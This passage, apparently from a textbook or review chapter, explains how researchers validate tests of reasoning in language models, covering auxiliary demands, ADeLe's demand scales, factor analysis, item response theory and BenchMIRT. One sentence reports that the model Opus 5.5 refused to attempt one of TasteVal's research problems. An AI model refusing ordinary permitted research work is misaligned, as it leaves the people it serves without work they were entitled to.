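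Unsolvable puzzles should not count as failures, and the river crossing is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat for three. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the unsolvable cases and found that models could solve some crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could give the solution in stages, so the output limit does not fully explain that result.

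A model that writes the program can state the procedure, though it may be recalling a textbook exercise, and it may still be unable to carry out a thousand steps reliably. Shojaee and colleagues' results are better evidence that models execute long procedures unreliably than that they lack the ability to reason, though for some purposes reliable execution is what matters.

Later work supports this reading. Meyerson and colleagues (2025) split a 20-disk puzzle into more than a million single moves and had separate copies of a small model vote on each one. The system made no errors. The small model could apply the rule at each step, while a surrounding program kept track of the sequence. The models in the original study are well over a year old, and a current model that can run code could use the textbook program. The puzzle would still be a useful test of long execution if the tester turned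 off code execution.

### Giving the auxiliary part to a fixed component

Meyerson and colleagues' program took over the part of the task that the small model did badly. The same idea can make comparisons between models fairer. In a test of how well a model chooses experiments, for example, programming is an auxiliary demand, because a model that chooses well but writes faulty code gets a poor result.

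*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates designing experiments from coding them. The tested model acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, reads a report of the results and decides what to try next. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and produces the report. The researcher never sees the code, and the agent is not told whether its instructions come from a model or a person. Other models monitor the messages in both directions to enforce this division.

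The test has eight unpublished problems from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They then calculated a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

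If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had an average multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

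Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data instead of a failure, which is reasonable for a test of ability.

Because the work is divided, the researcher has to explain each experiment in words and sees only part of what happened. To check whether this held models back, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent, which is no clear difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the uncertainty was wide, and when Opus 4.8 used the agent it was explaining its ideas to another copy of itself. A model from a different company might lose more by working through the agent.

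The auxiliary parts of a task are not always obvious. On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule, so models had to work out how to measure their own progress. Two models' multipliers roughly halved, although with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. Deciding how to measure progress seems to be part of good research judgement. If so, a task that supplies a clear score is easier partly because it tests less of that judgement, and the main results may overstate how well models would do on messier research.

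In *rTaste* (2026), a model proposes five small experiments, and a separate program attempts all of them, including the ones the model ranked last. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead asks models to choose between paired AI safety research proposals and compares their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people. This method requires no code or experiments, but experts' preferences are a weaker standard than experimental results.

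### When an excuse should count

A model's defenders could use this reasoning to dismiss any evidence that the model lacks an ability. Whenever the model fails, they can blame an auxiliary demand of the test, and if it fails again without that demand, they can blame another.

Grzankowski and colleagues look for the best explanation of a failure. They count it against an ability unless some explanation compatible with the ability is at least as good as the explanation that the model lacks it. Their example is a model that miscounts the letter *r* in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as the fragments "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake is more like a failure to see the letters than a failure to count them. A tester can easily check this explanation by separating the letters with spaces, which should improve the results if the explanation is right.

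A numerical example shows the value of retesting a model without a suspected auxiliary demand. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. The test includes an auxiliary demand so severe that a competent model would fail 80% of the time, while a model without the ability would always fail. One failure then lowers the probability of competence only from 50% to 44%. The tester then removes the demand, and a competent model would pass the new version 90% of the time and an incompetent one 10%. A pass raises the probability from 44% to 88%, and a failure lowers it to 8%. A second failure is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability because the auxiliary demand can no longer explain it.

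Researchers who blame a failure on an auxiliary demand (something the test requires besides the ability it measures) should predict, before running a new test without that demand, that performance will recover. They should also show that a system without the ability does not improve under the same change. Otherwise, the new test may be easier for any system, or the help it provides may explain the improvement.

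Some of the cases above come with such a control. Hu and Frank took many of their sentence pairs from a collection called BLiMP. On BLiMP, a simple model that only counts short runs of words chose the grammatical sentence about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for GPT-2. Such counts therefore do not explain most of GPT-2's success. In TasteVal, GPT-4 had a multiplier of only 0.03 despite having the same coding agent as the other models, so the agent was evidently not supplying the judgement. For the scrambled alphabet, a suitable control would be to give the code tool to a model that does badly even on ordinary letter analogies.

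A problem with the test may also explain only part of a drop in score. In Yan and colleagues' symbol test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost perfect addition to under 8%, possibly because it mistranslated the symbols. It is better to check this by measuring translation separately than by having a program translate the symbols back, which would prove nothing because it would restore the original question. If the model translated each symbol correctly 98% of the time, and a typical sum required 30 translations, it should still get about 55% of the sums right. Translation errors would then explain only about half of the drop.

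## Measuring an ability by raising the demands of the task

A tester can rate how much of an ability each question requires and find the level at which a model's success rate drops, much as an engineer can find the force at which a type of glass tends to break. This fits the view of an ability as a disposition. The tester can also rate auxiliary demands, rather than remove them, and take them into account when the model fails.

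A tester can measure the difficulty of an addition problem by counting its columns and carries, but reasoning has no obvious unit of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) proposed general scales for rating a task's demands in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and called the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

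### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences or everyday life. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. A separate measure, unguessability, is how hard it is to guess the answer.

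Each scale has a rubric that describes six levels of demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. One logic puzzle gives four statements about how five groups overlap, such as "all A are B", and asks what follows about the first and last groups. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. They suggest that a standard false-belief test, in which a character looks for an object that someone has moved, would be level 4 for understanding other minds.

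To make the scales comparable, the paper defines the levels by how rare a correct answer would be among people. A question's level is the lowest number *l* for which at least 95% of random groups of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people would include someone who answers correctly. (The paper has "highest" instead of "lowest", which must be a slip, because a larger group is always more likely to include such a person.) By this definition, between about 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000 people could answer a level 4 question.

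Zhou and colleagues use the definition only as a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to future work. The level given to the false-belief test, for example, is far from the definition, since most five-year-olds pass the standard version. The levels are therefore closer to expert judgements of difficulty than to measurements like the force of a blow.

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, rated every question on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any ratings that differed by two or more levels and otherwise took a majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The human raters' agreement with each other before discussion averaged 0.83.

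However, the index is lenient. By its standard formula, two raters who differed by exactly one level on every question would still score about 0.83. The agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell easy questions from hard ones, but it doesn't rule out frequent one-level errors on a scale with only six levels.

### From success rates to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the questions. For each model and scale, they calculated the success rate at each level. Most questions require several abilities, so they kept a question only if no other demand was higher than the one they were measuring. For example, the level 3 results for logical reasoning could include a question that also required level 2 verbal comprehension, but not one that required level 5 scientific knowledge.

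They then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates. In its usual form, the probability of success at demand level *x* is

*P*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>*k*(*x* − *b*)</sup>),

where *b* is the level at which the model succeeds half the time and *k* is how steeply success falls. The ability score is the area under this curve from level 0 upwards, which works out as ln(1 + e<sup>*kb*</sup>)/*k*. With *k* = 1 and *b* = 4, the area is 4.02, almost the same as *b*. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model should get about half of the level 4 questions right when the other demands are lower, not that it can solve most of them. The two measures differ for weak models that fail even at very low demands. If *b* is 0, the area is still 0.69, and it never becomes negative.

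Unlike an average, the ability score does not depend on how many hard questions the test includes. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of 3,785 natural science questions right and had an ability score of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level 5 question would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3, because the fit gives the same weight to each level with enough questions.

Scores above 5 are less reliable. The rubrics stop at 5+, so Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model fails at level 20. They added this artificial point to each curve and gave it half of the total weight. The score of a model that still does well at level 5 therefore depends partly on this assumption. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, got 84.3% of all the questions right, and the best models are now much stronger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the collection has very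 few good questions at level 5 or above.

### Comparing abilities with demands

In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Zhou and colleagues illustrate how the scores can explain a failure. Suppose a model has four abilities with scores of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0) on them. The model has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4, so the prediction is that it will fail. Comparing averages would be misleading, because the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. Improving the third ability should not help, but reducing the demand on the second should.

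This reasoning assumes that a surplus of one ability can't make up for a lack of another. In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues tested a formula that allows some compensation. It converts the difference between each ability and demand into a probability and takes a kind of average of the probabilities. In the example, the four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If we ignore the formula's term for guessing, the version that best separated successes from failures would combine these into a 57% chance of success, so it would not predict the failure that the example is meant to explain.

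The profiles are more convincing when they explain why benchmarks with similar labels give different results. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for abstraction. A typical GSM8K question requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, and the model got 90.5% of GSM8K right. It got only 13.3% right on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems that is also presented as a test of mathematical reasoning but whose demands are around 4 and sometimes 5.

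Across the 15 models, knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at understanding other minds. The last result is tentative, because the preprint mentions only about 300 questions that tested it.

### Familiarity, length and guessing

Atypicality is a rating of how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, on websites or in other tests. A model may have memorised the answer to a common question from its training data, which makes its ability look greater than it is. GPT-4o estimates atypicality from the question alone, so a low rating is a reason to suspect memorisation but doesn't prove it.

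Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to finish the task. Benchmark designers can make a test harder by combining many easy problems into one question, such as by requiring ten correct simple sums for a single mark. A model with an independent 95% chance on each sum would earn the mark only about 60% of the time. Its score would understate its ability to add because one slip loses the whole mark, much as one slip could spoil a long Tower of Hanoi solution.

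Unguessability is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four equally plausible options, and close to 100 for a good open-ended question. Scores rise when a question has fewer options and fall when plausible wrong ones are added, but the knowledge needed to work out the answer stays the same.

### What the benchmarks measured

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether each benchmark tests what its creators claim. They called a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions had an average demand of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they covered a range of levels. They called a sensitive benchmark specific if its average demand was below 2 on every scale unrelated to its stated purpose.

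None of the 20 benchmarks was both fully sensitive and specific. Only five were sensitive to anything they claimed to measure, and nine were sensitive only to things they didn't claim to measure. The remaining six, including GRE & GMAT and Date Arithmetic, weren't sensitive on any scale. The table gives some examples.

| Benchmark | What it claims to test | What it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
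| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem-solving and analysis | Atypicality |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation, including finding patients' details | Attention and scanning |
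| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, and identifying relevant information |

Some of these verdicts depend on how Zhou and colleagues translated the creators' claims into their own scales. They counted attention and scanning as unrelated to MedCalcBench's purpose, although finding a patient's details in a long note seems to require both.

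The thresholds are also the same whichever models are being tested. A reasoning test that requires level 2 reading would fail the specificity standard, but the reading would hardly affect the score of a model whose verbal comprehension is at level 5. A benchmark whose questions are all at level 4 would fail the sensitivity standard, but it could still distinguish a model at ability level 3 from one at level 5. The results are good evidence that many benchmarks mix several demands, but whether the mixture distorts a comparison depends on the models being compared.

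### Predicting success on new tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 demand levels and unguessability. They compared these forests with two baselines that used the text of the question. The first was a random forest given an average of numerical codes for the words, and the second was a small Llama model further trained to predict success.

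The preprint measures a predictor's accuracy by how often it gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The preprint also measures calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a model gets 70% of questions right where the predictor gave it an 80% chance, the gap is 0.1. The table shows the preprint's averages, which give more weight to stronger models, with calibration error in brackets.

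| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word codes | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked answers no better than the trained Llama model, though they were better calibrated. Their main advantage was on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, the word codes did no better than guessing. The demand levels were also less accurate on new benchmarks than on familiar tasks, especially for reasoning models. Their accuracy for o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

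The advantage looks smaller against a simpler baseline in the supplement. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the overall difficulty of each question from 1 to 5, and used only that rating to predict success. This scored 0.73 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. The full set of ratings scored only about 0.05 higher on new benchmarks, where good prediction matters most.

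The extraneous features also explain part of the success. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone scored 0.74 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new benchmarks. Removing them from the full set lowered its score by just 0.01 to 0.02, so the other scales contain much of the same information.

### Whether the named abilities explain the results

These predictions test the demand ratings much more directly than the ability scores, which the random forests don't use. The formula that compares abilities with demands scored at most 0.76, even on the questions Zhou and colleagues had used to estimate the abilities. That is well above chance, but only slightly better than the single difficulty rating.

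#### A list of abilities chosen in advance

A different list of abilities would produce different profiles. The team's *ADELE technical blog* defends a fixed list on the assumption that all cognitive tasks draw on a moderate number of basic capabilities, which people, animals and machines may share. Researchers could instead infer abilities from correlations among many models' scores, but the results can then change whenever they add new models to the sample. With fixed scales, a model's score does not depend on which other models they tested.

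That is an advantage for tracking progress over time, but it does not show that the list is right. Six of the 19 measures predicted success on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set (0.74 compared with 0.75). Zhou and colleagues keep the others because an ability that hardly separates today's models may separate later ones, as happened with reasoning when models began to write out long chains of thought. They consider two abilities distinct if many tasks could require a lot of one but little of the other. This is a reasonable way to define concepts, but models need not be organised in the same way.

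Others can add to the list. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same rubrics in a study that measures both a model's capabilities and its propensities, or what it tends to do.

#### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to mark the answers and was one of the models tested. Its own results were the easiest to predict, at 0.88 on familiar tasks, which would also happen if its ratings simply reflected what it found hard. But self-rating does not seem to explain the result, because GPT-4o was also the most predictable model for both text baselines, which did not use its ratings. It remained the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated the questions instead, and the average accuracy of predictions across all the models hardly changed.

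Hard questions are a bigger problem because a rater that can't solve a question may misjudge what the solution requires, and GPT-4o solved only 34.4% of OmniMath. The human check offers limited reassurance, since the human raters reported that some questions were beyond their expertise. To extend the scales to stronger models, researchers will need raters that can judge harder questions.

#### Human difficulty and model difficulty

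The rubrics describe what makes a question hard for people, but to a considerable extent they also predict what is hard for models. Zhou and colleagues looked at questions on which one demand was at least as high as every other. On 17 of the 18 scales, models failed more often as the level of that demand rose. The exception was spatial reasoning, and the link was also weak for understanding other minds and for everyday and social science knowledge. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable questions, but the rubrics for these scales may instead miss what makes such questions hard for a language model.

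Models have some difficulties that the ratings would miss. GPT-4.1, for instance, did much worse on Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems when only the wording changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar wordings would usually get the same ratings even if a model answered them differently. Counting the letters in "strawberry", which people find easy, is another likely example.

#### Prediction and cause

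A rating can predict failure without measuring its cause, although Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal. In their collection, questions that require more abstraction also tend to require more logical reasoning, with a correlation above 0.8. The rule for selecting questions doesn't separate the two, because it excludes a question only if another demand is higher than the one being measured. A question at level 4 for both counts towards both abilities, so a model that fails it because of poor abstraction also gets a lower score for logic.

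A better test would raise one demand while keeping the others fixed. For logical reasoning, a program could generate problems that need more and more steps, but with the same vocabulary, length and background knowledge. If the logic score measures logical reasoning, success should fall as the steps increase, and models with higher scores should be able to solve problems with more steps. Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating their scales with generated problems, but objected that the resulting scales would be too narrow and not comparable with each other. That is a good reason not to build the whole system from generated problems, but researchers could still use them to check individual scales.

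## Checking a probe against scores on other tests

Researchers can also check a reasoning test by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. If the test measures reasoning, models that do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests. This agreement is called convergent validity. Its scores should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities, such as knowledge, a pattern called discriminant validity. Under the nomological account, validating a test requires both kinds of evidence.

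### Three patterns of correlation

Suppose researchers give many models two reasoning tests and two knowledge tests. Test 1 in each subject is multiple-choice, and test 2 requires written answers. The table gives three invented sets of results. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no such relation.

| Pair of tests | Scores follow ability | All scores agree | Scores follow format |
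|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 and reasoning 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge 1 and knowledge 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning 1 and knowledge 1 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning 2 and knowledge 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning 1 and knowledge 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Reasoning 2 and knowledge 1 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

Only the "scores follow ability" column supports the claim that the reasoning tests measure reasoning. When all the scores agree, the reasoning tests agree with one another, but the scores don't show that they measure something different from the knowledge tests. When scores follow format, they mostly reflect how well a model handles multiple-choice or written answers. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed comparing several abilities across several formats to expose this problem.

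Even the favourable pattern could fit another construct, as Borsboom objected, such as the ability to follow long instructions.

Real results look more like the column in which all scores agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were once difficult for language models. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.64 and was positive for every pair. It ranged from 0.11, between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up objects' attributes in a list.

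### Factor analysis

Factor analysis is the simplest latent variable model. It explains correlations by assuming that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, influence many scores. With two factors, a model's score on test *i* is

score<sub>*i*</sub> = *l*<sub>*i*1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *l*<sub>*i*2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> + *e<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the model's levels on the two factors. The loadings *l* show how strongly each factor affects the test, and *e<sub>i</sub>* covers everything specific to that test, including errors.

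Suppose the scores and factors are standardized, and each test depends on one factor with a loading of 0.9. Two tests of the same factor then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the factors correlate at 0.4, tests of different factors correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32. These are the numbers in the column where scores follow ability. A single factor with a loading of 0.9 on all four tests produces the column where all scores agree.

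In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher chooses the number of factors and estimates every loading from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor, then checks how well that arrangement fits the data.

A good fit does not rule out other explanations. The textbook chapter *Validity*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that two related abilities can produce the same correlations as one general ability plus a separate, specific factor for each pair of tests. In the invented example, loadings of 0.57 on the general ability and 0.70 on the specific factors also give correlations of about 0.81 and 0.32. No amount of extra data from the same four tests would show which explanation is right.

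### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) works with single questions instead of whole tests. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. In most uses of item response theory (IRT), a program estimates ability and difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. ADeLe uses a similar curve, but GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question without looking at the results.

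A common extension adds a discrimination *a*, which controls how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and a chance *c* of guessing correctly:

*P*(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>).

With four equally plausible options, the chance of guessing correctly, *c*, is 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. *Fluid Benchmarking*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, estimated difficulty and discrimination for the questions in six benchmarks, including GSM8K.

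*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) explains that IRT can compare models that answered different questions because it controls for difficulty. Suppose one model gets 73% of questions with difficulty 0 right, and another gets 50% of questions with difficulty 2 right. The Rasch model gives the first an ability of 1 and the second an ability of 2, so the second is more able despite its lower score.

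Multidimensional IRT allows for several abilities. With two, the usual form is

*P*(correct) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*a*<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> − *d*)</sup>),

where *d* makes the question harder overall. If *a*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1 and *a*<sub>2</sub> is 1.5, the question mostly measures the second ability. This form also lets a surplus of one ability make up for a lack of the other. If both values of *a* are 1 and *d* is 3, a model with abilities (3, 0) has the same 50% chance as one with (0, 3). The program estimates these numbers but does not name the abilities. Researchers do that afterwards, by looking at which questions each one affects most.

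### Separating ability from model size

Kearns argues that factor models of language models' test scores tend to misidentify size as an ability. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a shared cause inferred from the scores will probably be size. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models. The factor that explained the most variation, which they called "comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that affected every test across 591 models, and named it "artificial general ability".

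Scaling laws predict a model's score from its number of parameters or the computing used to train it. A version by Ruan and colleagues (2024) first condenses scores on several benchmarks into a few capabilities, then uses these to predict scores on other tasks. The condensing method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. It has no term for measurement error, so if a benchmark's confusing answer format lowers some models' scores, the method treats the drop as a difference in capability.

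Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

- capability = weight × log(size) + a part that size does not explain
- test score = loadings × capabilities + an error specific to the test

Kearns also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing, as in IRT.

#### Results on the OpenLLM Leaderboard

The 4,395 models came from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that stopped taking entries in March 2025. In an ordinary factor model, one general factor explained 72% of the variation the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mostly affected simple tasks such as counting objects, the second affected tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third affected tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that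 the general factor was an illusion produced by model size.

The published results don't support that explanation well. Unlike the ordinary model, the structured model includes size and uses curves instead of straight lines. A version with the curves but without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curves therefore seem to have broken up the general factor. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The amount of training data also varies between models, so a broader measure of scale might explain more.

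Including size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened other measures of fit. These calculations count all 4,395 models as separate cases. Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, so Kearns's sample probably contains much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would provide.

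Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time. For each missing task, the methods learned from the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the highest 20%. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores) was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the method based on Ruan and colleagues' work, and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

The structured model was more accurate than its closest rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). Most of the difference in error came from a single task about the timing of events. Without that task, the errors would be 0.89 and 0.99. Both methods were clearly more accurate than size alone, but the evidence that the structured model finds more general capabilities is weak.

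### Safety tests that partly measure reasoning

Multidimensional IRT can also show when a test measures a different ability from the one it is named for. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, applies it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions came from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety, but the analysis did not use any information about what each benchmark was supposed to test. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

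Most benchmarks lined up with their intended purpose. The table shows some that did so only partly or not at all.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | What its scores followed |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | Mostly general reasoning |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Mostly general reasoning, with better reasoners getting lower scores |
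| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests | Safety, but much less so for requests to reproduce copyrighted text |
| WildJailbreak | Resistance to disguised harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless ones | Safety for the harmful requests, general reasoning for the harmless ones |

In Ai2's scoring of WMDP, a model does well if it refuses to share dangerous knowledge or doesn't have it, so a model that knows no chemistry looks safe.

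Lin (2026), in a Chinese-language news report for Sun Media, describes BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, as closer to a test of reading comprehension. Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and other researchers at Stanford reached a similar conclusion. One BBQ question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what without assuming that the older man is the one who struggles with technology. Other questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. A biased model can pass these by detecting the omission and choosing "unknown", while an unbiased model that fails to detect it may pick a person and appear biased.

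BBQ may still measure bias even though its scores correlate with reasoning scores. Weaker models might rely more on stereotypes because they are worse at using the evidence they are given. To tell whether a model's errors come from stereotypes or from poor reading, a tester could ask questions that leave out the same information but describe people to whom no stereotype applies. A model that guesses just as often on those questions probably has trouble reading them.

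The dimension called "general reasoning" may also reflect knowledge and the general advantages of larger models. One of the benchmarks behind it was MMLU-Pro, which Zhou and colleagues found was sensitive to knowledge of applied sciences. Ai2 acknowledges that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. An ordinary average score predicted how models would rank on unseen questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did, so BenchMIRT is more useful for examining questions than for ranking models.

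### Using tests made for people

Psychologists have already checked many human tests in these ways, but their evidence supports using the same tests on models only if the tests have *measurement invariance*. A test has this property if it relates to the construct in the same way in people and models, so a person and a model with the same level of the ability would have the same expected score.

Researchers usually use confirmatory factor analysis to check in stages whether a test measures the same thing in two groups. They first check whether the same questions belong to the same factors in both groups, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether members of the two groups who have the same level on a factor find the questions equally hard.

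Psychologists often test working memory by asking people to repeat a list of digits backwards. A person has to hold the digits in mind, but a language model still has them in its prompt. The test might therefore have a loading of 0.8 on working memory in people and almost none in models, in which case a model's score would be weak evidence about its memory. Even if the loadings matched, the task might be easier for every model than for a person with the same working memory. A model that matched the average human score would then have a worse memory than the average person.

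A single question can also be harder for one group than for another with the same ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The groups may be different families of models, and the cause may be as minor as how each family splits words into fragments.

The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) makes two objections to using human tests on models. Models don't belong to the population that psychologists used to calibrate the test, so the loadings may differ. The construct may not apply to models either, because psychologists developed it to describe people with bodies and social lives. Mancoridis and colleagues' keystone sets raise a similar problem for single concepts, since a short exam that catches people's mistakes may miss a model's.

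#### Evidence from questionnaires and benchmarks

Most direct comparisons concern personality and attitudes. In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two established personality questionnaires to people and three language models. The human and model answers had different factor structures, and the researchers concluded that the human traits may not exist in the models at all.

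*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines newer models that answered workplace surveys as if they were human. The models often merged qualities that people's answers keep apart. On average, the models' answers failed to separate 7.7 of 11.4 pairs of subscales (68%), while people's answers failed to separate 4 of 12 (33%). However, the models' answers did reproduce the factor structure of a questionnaire on work performance.

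The same study shows how a similarity score can mislead. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the models' factors had an average similarity of 0.859 to the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But random data averaged 0.764, and ten models had scores within the range expected by chance, some as high as 0.856.

These results are only indirect evidence about ability tests, because a model can adopt a personality on request more easily than it can acquire a skill. Ilić and Gignac's study is more relevant. They assigned benchmark tasks to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and could not get an acceptable fit. Only a simpler statistical model fitted, with the general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The human structure may be wrong for AI models, but the benchmarks may also have been poor tests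 of the human abilities.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, borrows the structure of human abilities more directly. It defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with a well-educated adult, and divides the comparison into ten broad abilities adapted from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, each worth 10% of the total score. The scores can serve as a checklist of things an adult can do even if models' abilities are not related in the same way as people's. But someone who takes a high reasoning score to mean that a model has what psychologists call reasoning, and expects it to do well wherever a person with that score would, needs evidence of invariance.

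That evidence would be hard to collect even if many people and models took the same tests. Kearns points out that developers may release only the models that do well, and that the available models change quickly, so it is unclear what population a sample of models represents.

### Do the abilities depend on the sample?

Voudouris and colleagues object more generally to latent variable models that use only scores, because these models define a question's difficulty by how often systems fail it. Two questions can then have the same difficulty but require completely different skills. Such a model also doesn't show researchers how to write a new question of a chosen difficulty. A system's estimated ability can also change when researchers add or remove other systems, a problem that ADeLe's fixed scales avoid.

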